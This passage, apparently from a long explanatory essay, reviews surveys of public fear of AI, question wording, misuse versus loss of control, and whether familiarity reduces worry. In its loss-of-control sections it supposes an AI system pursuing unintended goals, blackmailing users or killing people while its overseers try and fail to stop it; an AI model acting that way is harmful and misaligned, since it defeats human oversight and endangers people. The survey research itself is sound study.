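AI therefore entered the top ten when a lower percentage was enough to get in. Harm to politics, at 51.9%, would have ranked 13th in the 2025 list, and harm to the economy, at 49.7%, would have ranked 17th, the same place job replacement held that year. Ashley Kranjac, a Chapman sociologist quoted by Tangermann, similarly cautioned that "the top 10 doesn't tell the full story" and that many fears had fallen. Even the survey's founder, Christopher Bader, seems to have been misled by the ranks. He suggested that rising fears of biological warfare and terrorism might reflect a general sense of uncertainty, but the percentages for both had fallen since 2025 while their ranks rose.

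In the 2026 survey, about half of American adults said they were afraid of what AI could do to politics or the economy, roughly as many as feared a financial collapse. Those who used AI often were less afraid.

### First of fifteen threats in Australia

"AI-enabled attacks" ranked first among 15 possible threats to Australia in a July 2025 survey by the Australian National University. *No worries?* (Medcalf, Wilford and colleagues, 2026) reports this survey and two others on national security, from November 2024 and February 2026. All three were nationally representative, with more than 20,000 participants in total. In July 2025, people rated how serious a threat each issue posed to Australia over the next ten years, and 77% rated AI-enabled attacks "moderate" or "major". Next came a severe economic crisis (75%), disruption of critical supplies (74%), disinformation (73%) and foreign interference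 (72%). Climate change was not in the top five, and military conflict with another country came seventh (64%).

The same participants also judged how likely each threat was within five years and how bad its consequences would be. Three of the other threats show how much the choice of question matters.

| Threat (July 2025) | Moderate or major threat | More likely than not within five years | Major or catastrophic consequences |
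|---|---|---|---|
| Severe economic crisis | 75% | 85% | 76% |
| Military conflict with another country | 64% | 68% | 64% |
| Foreign military attack on Australia | 42% | 45% | 79% |

A foreign military attack came last of the 15 threats for seriousness and likelihood, but first for consequences. People seem to have judged seriousness more by how likely a threat was than by how bad it would be. This probably raised the seriousness rating of AI-enabled attacks, which were among six threats that between 85% and 89% of participants considered more likely than not within five years.

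People may also have had fairly ordinary attacks in mind. In the university's November 2025 focus groups, participants described AI and cyber threats as already happening, and mentioned recent data breaches and sophisticated scams. A person can reasonably call scams a serious threat to the country without thinking they could kill anyone. Confidence in the country's defences was also low, with only 4% rating Australia "very" or "fully" prepared for AI-enabled attacks.

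In the February 2026 survey, 78% rated cyber threats as serious, ahead of violent extremism aimed at part of the community (77%), a world in which no rules restrain strong states (73%) and a terrorist attack (72%). The survey's summary gives no separate figure for AI. Many cyberattacks now involve AI, so the 78% may include much of the earlier worry about AI-enabled attacks, but it would be wrong to treat the earlier figure and this one as a trend.

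Recent events also affect these ratings. The share of Australians who considered terrorism a serious threat rose from 59% in July 2025 to 72% in February 2026, two months after the mass killing at Bondi in Sydney. Bader likewise linked Americans' greater fear of a world war to the conflict with Iran. A threat's rank in a given year may depend a good deal on news from the preceding months.

### Rankings of what could end humanity

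Two surveys from 2024 asked about a much more extreme outcome, human extinction, and placed AI very differently.

Between 18 January and 5 February 2024, the University of Queensland surveyed 1,141 Australian adults online and weighted the results to match the national population using census data. Participants judged AI the third most likely cause of human extinction, after nuclear war and climate change and ahead of a pandemic or an asteroid impact. About one in three thought AI was at least "moderately likely" to cause human extinction within 50 years.

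Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list, in their own words, "three things that you think would be most likely" to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. The researchers had a language model sort the answers into categories, checked its work by hand and weighted the results to match the British adult population. They estimated that 58% of British adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 25% asteroids and other cosmic events, 10% natural disasters, and 9% AI or robots.

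Respondents in both surveys ranked nuclear war and climate change ahead of AI. Australians considered AI a more likely cause of extinction than pandemics or asteroids, while Britons named pandemics about four times as often as AI and cosmic events almost three times as often.

| Survey | What people judged | What AI does in the question | AI's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman, April 2026 | Fear | Harms the political process | 3rd, behind corruption and world war |
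| Australian National University, July 2025 | Seriousness over ten years | Enables attacks | 1st of 15 |
| University of Queensland, early 2024 | Likelihood | Causes human extinction | 3rd, behind nuclear war and climate change |
| Rethink Priorities, summer 2024 | Likeliest causes, in people's own words | Causes human extinction | Behind climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics, cosmic events and natural disasters |

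The surveys took place in different countries and years, so no single feature can explain all the differences, but some comparisons isolate part of the effect.

### Naming a threat or picking it from a list

The pollster YouGov has asked the British public nearly the same question as Rethink Priorities, but let participants choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list. In 2023, 17% chose AI or robots, almost twice the 9% who would have named AI unprompted in Rethink Priorities' later survey.

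The real difference is probably larger, because people gave fewer answers to YouGov. Rethink Priorities points out that almost all of its participants gave three answers, whereas YouGov's percentages add up to about two choices per person. AI's 9% in the open question is therefore about 3% of all answers (9 divided by 3), and its 17% in the YouGov poll is about 8.5% of all choices (17 divided by 2). By this rough measure, putting AI on the list nearly tripled its share, while climate change had about 19% in both surveys (58 divided by 3 and 38 divided by 2).

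When the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit organisation, asked Americans in an open question to name the top three causes of extinction by 2100, about 7% included AI. But when Rethink Priorities asked Americans in another survey for the probability of extinction through AI by the same date, half answered about 15% or more, although the most common answer was around 1%. Rethink Priorities offers two possible explanations for why few people name AI unprompted. Extinction through AI may not occur to people until they see it suggested, at which point they find it plausible. Or they may think of it but worry about looking silly, and feel more comfortable giving that answer when the survey lists it. The survey results don't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, a low figure in an open question does not mean that people reject the idea.

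The supplied list had much less effect on AI's rank. Britons still chose nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%), pandemics (29%) and an asteroid (20%) more often than AI. The order was the same as in the open question, except that nuclear war and climate change swapped places. Supplying a list therefore does not by itself explain why AI ranked above pandemics and asteroids in the Queensland survey.

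The limit of three answers could explain some of it, because any threat a person ranks fourth or lower goes uncounted. If everybody in a country thought AI was the fourth most likely cause of extinction, nobody would name it and it would score 0%, the same as a threat no one takes seriously. If the same people rated the likelihood of each threat separately, AI would come fourth. A fairly new danger that many people find plausible but few put first will do better when people rate each threat separately.

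The limit also makes each threat's score depend on how often people choose the others. Rethink Priorities found that voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, although the party had not raised the subject in its manifesto. These voters were also much less likely to name climate change, which freed one of their choices for a less obvious threat. Rethink Priorities suggests this as one possible reason but advises caution about the result because it had no ready explanation for it.

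A questionnaire's subject may also affect how people rank AI. The Queensland survey was about the risks of AI, so its participants had good reason to be thinking about AI when they compared it with asteroids. Rethink Priorities asked about extinction in general and never suggested AI. Polls about AI alone direct even more attention to it, and they produce no ranking because they include no other hazards. In one such poll, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about AI as a possible threat to human survival.

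### What "AI" does in the question

Chapman's 2026 survey is close to an experiment on wording, because the same people rated several AI items on the same scale in the same month, and only the harm differed. AI harming politics ranked third and AI hurting the economy seventh. AI hurting the environment ranked just behind high medical bills, which were 18th. AI replacing people at work and AI damaging personal relationships ranked lower, but still in the top 25. If Chapman had asked only about relationships, newspapers would not have reported AI in the top ten.

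The items describe different harms, and people may have good reasons to fear some more than others. But wording can also have a large effect when the meaning changes much less. The Chapman lists for 2024 and 2025 contain both "terrorist attack" and "terrorism", which name nearly the same danger but ranked 18 places apart in both years. In 2025, 49.9% were afraid of a terrorist attack (15th) and 42.0% of terrorism (33rd). In 2024 the gap was 9.4 points, and they ranked 9th and 27th. Some of the difference may come from where each item stood in the questionnaire or how it was introduced.

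A gap of that size would have changed AI's ranking in Australia. In the July 2025 survey, only five points separated first place from fifth, so a wording that lowered AI's score by six points would have moved it from first to fifth at best. "AI-enabled attacks" is a strong wording because it describes someone using AI to attack, so people only have to decide how serious that is. A neutral item such as "advances in AI" might well have scored lower. The university's two military items differ in a similar way. "Military conflict with another country" scored 64% and came seventh, while "foreign military attack on Australia" scored 42% and came last, though a foreign attack would be one form of military conflict.

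Small gaps typically separate the items on such lists, so ranks exaggerate the differences in the underlying percentages. In Chapman's 2026 top ten, third and tenth place are only 4.6 percentage points apart. A small gain or loss in that range could move AI several places, while corruption could lose three points and still rank first.

How finely researchers divide a danger matters as well. Chapman's 2025 list had separate items for Russia (53.7%), North Korea (49.8%) and Iran (48.0%) using nuclear weapons, so nuclear war occupied three places and none of them was very high. Rethink Priorities separated nuclear weapons from war in general. When it combined them, 75% of people had named one or the other, and war moved ahead of climate change into first place. AI stayed at 9%, since it had only one category to begin with. (A separate category covered technology in general.)

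The surveys are still useful. War ranks above AI in most of them, whatever the format, and people in different countries are similarly willing to take AI seriously once it is on the list. But a claim such as "AI is the third greatest fear" is incomplete unless it specifies the harm, the question asked and the other items on the list.

### Fear rankings and the dread scale

Chapman asks only whether people are afraid and lets them decide what counts as being afraid. The dread scale combines ratings of several separate qualities, so a high place in a fear ranking is not the same as a high position on that scale.

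Fear surveys and ratings of dread can rank familiar hazards very differently. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants dreaded nuclear power most and considered flying just as catastrophic. In Chapman's 2025 survey, a nuclear accident or meltdown came 30th of 67, with 43.4%, and flying came 64th, with 17.7%. Credit card fraud ranked above both, with 48.8%. Few people would call card fraud catastrophic, but many have experienced it and expect it to happen again. Expectation probably counts for more in a fear survey than in ratings of dread.

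Fear rankings also do not measure the unknown dimension. In Chapman's 2025 list, 25.9% of participants feared "technology that I don't understand", while 49.2% feared AI replacing people at work. Participants apparently worried more about a consequence they could picture than about unfamiliarity. That fits the Italian ratings of generative AI, where unfamiliarity and perceived risk were almost unrelated.

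The fears that ranked third and fourth in Chapman's 2026 results are perhaps the best example of what a single fear question leaves out. Almost exactly the same share of Americans feared AI harming the political process as feared a loved one becoming seriously ill. Illness is an old danger that people understand fairly well, and it usually affects one family at a time. Harm to politics from AI is new and would affect a whole country at once, and it could do so without killing anyone. The two would probably score quite differently on the nine scales, but the percentages of people who fear them don't show that difference.

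## Do people fear misuse of AI, or AI that escapes human control?

People who tell pollsters that AI is dangerous may be thinking of job loss, scams that use cloned voices, or a machine that nobody can switch off.

Everyday harms, such as job loss, wrong answers and loss of privacy, come from ordinary use of AI. They can happen without anyone intending harm, even when the AI works as its makers planned. Misuse is harm done by people who use AI, for example, to write scams or design a weapon. Loss of control is harm that follows when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The usual worry is that such a system would be misaligned, meaning it would pursue goals its developers and users did not intend.

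Some cases fall under more than one heading. If a criminal released an AI agent that nobody, including the criminal, could stop, the harm would begin as misuse and end as loss of control. Most polls don't separate the three, and people can agree that AI is a threat while imagining different events.

### People using AI, or AI acting by itself

The Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September 2026 came close to separating misuse from loss of control. It asked American adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming humanity.

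| Threat to human survival | Share | Greater concern | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 38% | Humans using AI to do harm | 52% |
| Somewhat concerned | 35% | Autonomous AI agents doing harm | 33% |
| Not so concerned | 14% | No harm to humanity (volunteered) | 2% |
| Not concerned at all | 11% | No opinion | 12% |

In the poll, 73% had at least some concern about human survival. This figure can't be compared directly with the 52% who were more concerned about misuse, because respondents to that question had to choose one danger even if both terrified them. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm. The poll shows that more people put misuse first, but not how much more it worries them.

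Although 73% of adults were concerned about human survival, only 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents than about misuse. So at least 40% of adults (73 minus 33), more than half of those concerned about survival, were not more concerned about agents than about misuse. Many of them may fear autonomous agents too, but the 73% is clearly larger than the share of adults whose main fear is AI acting by itself.

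Misuse may come first because people think it is more likely, not because they think it would be worse. In the German study of 71 scenarios, misuse by criminals scored 11 points higher than AI escaping human control on personal risk, but 50 points higher on likelihood. Quinnipiac's question doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

### How many people think AI could destroy humanity

Two weeks before Quinnipiac's results came out, Politico published a poll on whether advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), the polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online between 13 and 15 September, with a margin of error of ±2.2 points. Of these, 17% called the outcome "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Together, these make up 63%, which news reports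 rounded to two-thirds. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

Landymore's headline overstates the poll's findings. The poll asked how great the risk was, and a person can consider a risk moderate without being terrified of it. Of those polled, 37% chose one of the stronger answers, "significant" or "almost certain". Still, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk, so the view was common in both parties.

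Australians seem much less worried when the question is a plain yes or no. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports a text-message survey of 3,543 adults from 2 to 4 October 2025. When asked whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades", 25% said yes, up from 20% in 2023, and 75% said no. Sampling error is only about 1.4 points either way, so the rise is probably real if the 2023 sample was comparable.

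The gap between 25% in Australia and 63% in the United States could reflect the country, the year or the question. Roy Morgan set a limit of twenty years and offered no middle answer, so someone who thought extinction possible but unlikely had to decide whether to answer "yes". In the Politico poll, the same person could choose a "very small" risk. The Politico poll also followed several weeks of alarming news. A researcher had just left the AI company Anthropic, accusing it of "gambling with our lives", and Anthropic's chief executive had called for the leading companies to slow down.

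Neither question specifies how AI would end humanity, so a person could answer yes while thinking of a dictator with AI-designed weapons.

### What people mention in their own words

Roy Morgan also asked people to explain their general opinion of AI, and they mostly cited everyday harms. Among those who thought AI creates more problems than it solves, the most common reasons were loss of critical thinking and creativity (20%), inaccuracy (19%), environmental damage (18%), misinformation and deepfakes (17%) and job loss (14%). These top five reasons include misinformation and deepfakes, which are at least partly misuse, but not loss of control to AI.

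People with a favourable view of AI described it as a neutral tool in a fifth of the reasons they gave, putting the responsibility on its users. One person wrote, "AI doesn't create problems. People do." This view rules out an AI system causing harm through goals of its own.

American answers were similar. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on polling of over 10,000 people between April and August 2025, found that two-thirds did not trust AI to be safe. Their main reasons were that it produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can use it and that it lacks sufficient control and regulation. People who gave the last reason may want governments to restrain AI companies, without fearing that AI will escape human control.

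These answers are better evidence of what comes to mind than of what people fear most. Roy Morgan asked about the problems AI creates, in the present tense, which invites people to mention things that are already happening. The open question about extinction in the Rethink Priorities survey had a similar weakness.

### Do warnings of extinction distract people from present harms?

Some critics of extinction warnings argue that they distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

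The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate harms to society, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

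Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they judged how likely AI was to cause each outcome or "be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix likelihood with seriousness, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three questions.

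In the third experiment, participants rated immediate harms well above existential ones for both capability and likelihood. They also rated the benefits higher than existential risks on both. But they rated existential and immediate risks about the same for impact.

The table shows how reading the existential headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted p-value accounts for the large number of hypotheses the researchers tested, and a value below 0.05 is usually considered statistically significant.

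| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
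| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the warnings had distracted people, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen. Six of the seven estimates rose, although only one rise was statistically significant. The exception, the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second experiment, fell by almost half a point and narrowly missed significance. The third experiment did not reproduce that fall. The 95% range calculated from its figures is roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so any drop in that sample's population was probably small.

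The experiments are therefore good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about present harms, at least immediately afterwards. But they used only five headlines in a single sitting, with participants recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, notes that the result also leaves open whether extinction warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Regulators have limited time, so they could neglect present harms even if the public still worried about them.

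The evidence that immediate harms worry people more than existential risks do is weaker than the summary suggests. Hoes and Gilardi describe their participants as "much more concerned" about immediate risks, but the three questions they report measure capability, likelihood and impact, and a person can worry about an event they think is unlikely. The equal ratings for impact are also odd, since the end of humanity would presumably matter more than biased hiring software. Perhaps many participants didn't take the existential outcomes literally, or had already rated the immediate harms near the top of the scale.

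The study also grouped everyday harms, such as job losses and bias, with forms of misuse, such as misinformation, under immediate risks. So it can't show whether people worry more about misuse than about loss of control.

### Does that ordering still hold in 2026?

Everyday harms still seem more likely to most people than extinction does. A Quinnipiac University poll released in March 2026 found that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs. In an April poll reported in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026), 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped, while 56% thought it hurt job creation and 21% thought it helped. In a poll of 3,008 people from late May and early June, by contrast, 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain,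 2026). These polls used different questions and samples, but the gap is large and in the same direction as in the experiments.

The order is much less clear when people say what matters to them. In October, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten Americans thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers. If people cared much more about jobs than about control, the two shares should have differed, although questions that let people call everything important tend to hide such differences.

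By then, people were worried about both misuse and loss of control. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. None of these polls used the same questions as the Zurich researchers, so it is uncertain whether opinion has changed since 2024 or whether questions about concern give different results from questions about likelihood.

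### Does the public already dread misaligned AI?

The evidence for this claim is fairly strong if "dread" just means worry and "misaligned" means out of control. A third of Americans fear autonomous agents more than human misuse. In an earlier poll covered by Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become so advanced that "humans won't be able to control it anymore". 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, so at least one American in ten thought people would likely lose control of AI but didn't think it likely to destroy humanity.

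But dread in the psychometric sense is more than worry, and none of these polls measured it. Voters' stated priorities give some reason to doubt that they dread AI in this sense. In Jain's poll, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction ranked at least two other issues higher.

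Jain's title describes this as not caring, which is too harsh. A voter may rank the cost of living higher because it hurts now, or because no candidate seems able to do anything about extinction. But if 27% thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without ranking AI highly, only about 2% both thought it likely and ranked AI highly. That is roughly a third of the voters who ranked AI among their top issues, so most of them must have had some other reason for ranking it there.

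There is even less evidence about public views of misalignment itself, because the national polls above don't mention goals that nobody intended. California Insider's *Survey reveals growing concerns about artificial intelligence* reported on one questionnaire that did, in which 76% agreed that advanced AI would develop "objectives not explicitly specified by humans" and 79% agreed that AI would at some point act in ways that conflict with human interests. The respondents were the outlet's own readers, so the percentages don't describe the public. The wording about objectives also covers harmless cases, such as a system setting itself a sensible intermediate step.

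Some of the concern may have as much to do with politics as with the technology. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of American liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in its latest poll, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups had seen AI improve, but liberals may have followed different news, or they may distrust the companies and the administration in charge of AI. In a May 2026 CBS News poll, 78% of adults thought AI companies were trying to promote AI use to give themselves more power. Someone who believes this could well be thinking of AI's owners when they say that AI threatens humanity.

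### What a question about loss of control would have to say

People who agree that "AI could threaten humanity" accept that a very bad outcome involving AI is possible. They may still think the chance is tiny, and may have in mind AI as a weapon, a cause of social decline or an independent actor.

More specific wording doesn't always separate fear of misuse from fear of losing control. In a poll covered by GovTech's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity*, 67% feared that AI would have "uncontrollable consequences". Mass unemployment could be such a consequence even if every AI system obeyed its owner. Bullfinch Group's *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) asked 2,000 adults whether AI could be used in dangerous ways, such as developing weapons or "blackmailing users". Of these, 63% said yes, but the blackmailer could be a criminal or the AI itself.

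Quinnipiac's phrase "autonomous AI agents" also fails to isolate loss of control, because a person could order an autonomous agent to do harm. A question about loss of control would have to specify that nobody told the AI to cause the harm and that people tried to stop it and failed. To isolate misalignment as well, the question would have to specify that the AI caused the harm because it was pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. Otherwise some respondents will imagine a malfunction, like a car whose brakes fail.

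The harm and the time limit should also be the same in every version. Researchers could then randomly give each participant one of these descriptions:

| Cause | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Unspecified | Within 20 years, AI causes the deaths of a million people. |
| Misuse | Within 20 years, a group of people uses AI to kill a million people. The AI does what they tell it to do. |
| Loss of control | Within 20 years, an AI system kills a million people. Nobody told it to harm anyone, and the people in charge of it try to stop it but can't. |
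| Loss of control through misalignment | The same as the previous wording, with this added: The system is pursuing a goal that its developers did not intend. |

Each person would rate how likely the event is and, separately, how much they dread it. If the two loss-of-control versions scored as high on dread as the misuse version but lower on likelihood, Quinnipiac's 52% to 33% result would mostly reflect what people expect to happen. People given the unspecified version could also describe how they imagined the deaths would occur.

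The dread question could use the wording of the 1978 scale. Researchers could then compare the answers with ratings of nuclear power and X-rays, preferably new ones from the same participants.

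## Does fear of AI fade as people get used to it?

If people fear AI because it is new, using it should make them less afraid. The Italian ratings cast some doubt on this explanation, because how unfamiliar workers found generative AI was almost unrelated to how risky they rated it. Using AI could still calm people in other ways, for example by showing them that a chatbot is helpful.

### Frequent users worry less about some things

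In Chapman's 2026 survey, 46% of people who used AI at least weekly feared that it would harm the political process, compared with 55% of those who never used it, according to カラパイア. The researchers did not claim that using AI had reduced the fear. David Brancaccio, who covered the survey for Marketplace, couldn't tell from the data whether using AI makes people trust it or whether frequent users were already optimistic about technology. Fear may also lead people to avoid AI, which would produce the same gap.

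Seth Benzell, who studies the economics of AI, thinks fear of AI may decline as more people use it. But even if using AI is the only reason weekly users are less afraid than other Americans, 46% of Americans would still be afraid if everyone used it weekly.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, gives a more detailed breakdown. It groups 1,320 American adults, surveyed in June and July 2026, by how often they had used AI in the past month. Light users had used it between once and a few times, and heavy users many times or almost every day. The table shows how many in each group expected AI to have a negative impact over the next ten years.

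| Expected negative impact on ... | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 57% | 50% | 49% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users were about half as likely as non-users to expect AI to harm the country overall, but just as likely to expect harm to jobs and privacy. Non-users were more often unsure, which hides a small difference on jobs. Among those who gave an opinion, 67% of non-users and 60% of heavy users expected harm to jobs, compared with 64% and 31% for harm to the country overall.

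The gap should have been similar in every row if heavy users were simply enthusiasts, or if using AI calmed people about it in general. Perhaps people mainly revise their views about effects they can see for themselves. Someone who uses a chatbot daily can judge whether it helps them learn, but finds out little about what the company does with their data. This explanation fits only partly, since most users are in no special position to observe children's safety online.

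The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* covers a poll of 51,993 Americans that YouGov conducted for Anthropic in late 2025. Among people who used AI daily at work, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of non-users. The two groups probably have different kinds of jobs, so the gap may not come from using AI.

The Annenberg researchers had interviewed 1,241 of the same people in February and March, so they could run a better test by checking whether people who took up AI between the two interviews became less negative than people whose use stayed the same. The published tables don't include this comparison, but they do show that the gap is unstable. In the earlier survey, light users were about as negative about AI's overall impact as non-users (47% and 46%), and only heavy users were less negative, at 34%. Even a comparison over time could mislead, because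 some people may warm to AI before they start using it. Researchers would learn more by giving randomly chosen non-users access to AI and a reason to use it.

### Use has risen, but worry hasn't fallen

Americans' use of AI has grown quickly. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share who never used it in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of adults had used a chatbot or similar tool in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025.

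Worry did not fall over the same period. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since, even as use has grown.

Other measures have worsened. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans in Quinnipiac's March poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Trust had risen gradually over the previous two years, as one would expect if people were getting used to AI, but it has stopped rising.

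*Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, September 2026) reported that 39% of 1,277 adults polled thought AI was having a negative impact on society. This was the highest figure since Reuters and the pollster Ipsos first asked the question in March, but only three points above August's. The poll's margin of error was three points, so the rise since August could easily be chance.

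In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported in October, 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov (2026) had found 65% four months earlier. Neither result shows whether people are becoming more or less afraid, and someone can enjoy using AI while wanting its makers to slow down.

These trends are weaker evidence than they seem against the idea that familiarity reduces fear. Weekly use rose by 13 percentage points between early 2025 and May 2026. Suppose all the new weekly users had never used AI before, and using it gave them the views of existing weekly users. Given Chapman's nine-point gap, national fear would then fall by only about 1.2 points (0.13 × 9). Even with the 25-point gap in the Annenberg survey, it would fall by about three points. Most polls could not reliably detect a change that small, and a few weeks of bad news could cancel it. The trends show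 that familiarity has not had a strong enough effect to bring worry down, but it may still have some effect.

Comparisons between age groups fit less well with the idea that fear of AI fades as people get used to it. In the Annenberg survey, 15% of adults under 30 had not used AI in the past month, compared with 34% of those aged 65 and over. Yet 47% of the younger group expected AI's overall impact to be negative, compared with 30% of the older group. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reports that the share of under-30s in Pew's surveys who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026.

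CBS News suggested that familiarity with AI might explain why younger adults in its May 2026 poll were somewhat less likely to expect job losses. Other polls found young people more pessimistic. In the Annenberg survey, 69% of under-30s expected AI to be bad for employment, compared with 50% of people aged 65 and over, and the Quinnipiac University Poll found Generation Z the most pessimistic about jobs. Young people have most of their careers ahead of them, and worry about those careers could outweigh any comfort they get from using AI.

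### Unintended consequences

The Annenberg Public Policy Center has also tested whether novelty explains the public's low opinion of AI scientists. In *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, a national sample of adults judged scientists on their credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, willingness to correct mistakes and benefit to society. They viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. The main reason was prudence, because people thought AI science was causing unintended consequences.

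Opinions did not improve significantly from 2024 to 2025 as AI became commonplace, which suggests that people's wariness is not just a reaction to something new. One year is a short time, though, and people may distrust AI scientists while growing more comfortable with AI products.

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025. Of the respondents, 69.5% agreed at least somewhat that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. Almost half (48.6%) rated AI's risk to society at one of the top two levels on a five-level scale, but only 24.1% rated the risk to themselves that high.

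The researchers had run a similar survey in 2022, before ChatGPT. They describe the trends as similar, but in a passage mainly about party differences, and they print no 2022 figures, so their report doesn't show whether perceived risk rose or fell as chatbots became common.

Some of the survey's other results suggest why using AI might not be enough to make people less afraid of it. People considered generative AI, the kind many of them had used, somewhat less risky for society than AI in general, with 40.3% choosing one of the top two risk levels. Familiarity could explain the difference, but so could the survey's description of AI in general, which mentioned military and police uses. And 53.3% had seen AI give them "a wrong answer that sounded real", so their experience included evidence that AI can fail in ways that are hard to notice.

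Using AI also doesn't seem to teach people much about how it works. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on 5,154 adults who judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49% right on average, compared with 48% for all respondents, although 82% of daily users said they understood the basics. People may get used to AI without learning more about what could go wrong.

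### Why nuclear power never became ordinary

Nuclear power shows that people can become more familiar with a technology without rating it as much safer. It still ranked second of thirty hazards for perceived risk in 2013, although it seemed less unknown than in 1978. Microwave ovens also scored high on the unknown dimension in Slovic's 1987 map, and they are now ordinary kitchen appliances. But they scored low on dread, so people may never have been very afraid of them.

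Commercial aviation is a better comparison because Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants thought it about as catastrophic and hard to control as nuclear power. They still rated flying only about half as risky. They also considered it much more voluntary and much less new. Nuclear power stations had been producing electricity for over fifty years by then, so time alone had evidently not made reactors familiar. Passengers choose to fly and nearly always land safely, while most people know reactors only from the news. Comparing only two technologies can't show which of these differences mattered most.

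Handguns and smoking also ranked near the top in 2013, though both are familiar and well understood. The hazards that still seem very risky after decades have no single quality in common. Handguns and cigarettes kill many people every year. Nuclear power kills far fewer, but people think it could kill many at once, and that those exposed have little choice or control. Getting used to a hazard doesn't remove either reason for concern.

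Chatbots are more like flying in this respect, because people mostly choose to use them and usually nothing terrible happens. An AI system that escaped human control would be more like a reactor accident. People could not opt out of the danger, and they would have learned little about it from years of using chatbots safely. Everyday use will therefore probably reduce fear of chatbots more than fear of advanced AI.

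### How a small accident causes a large fear

Novelty may matter more when something goes wrong. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed a framework to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes cause great public concern. In the first stage, information passes through scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends, who each leave some things out and add their own interpretation. Heavy coverage, disputes between experts, dramatic details and powerful associations, such as nuclear energy with mushroom clouds, can increase concern.

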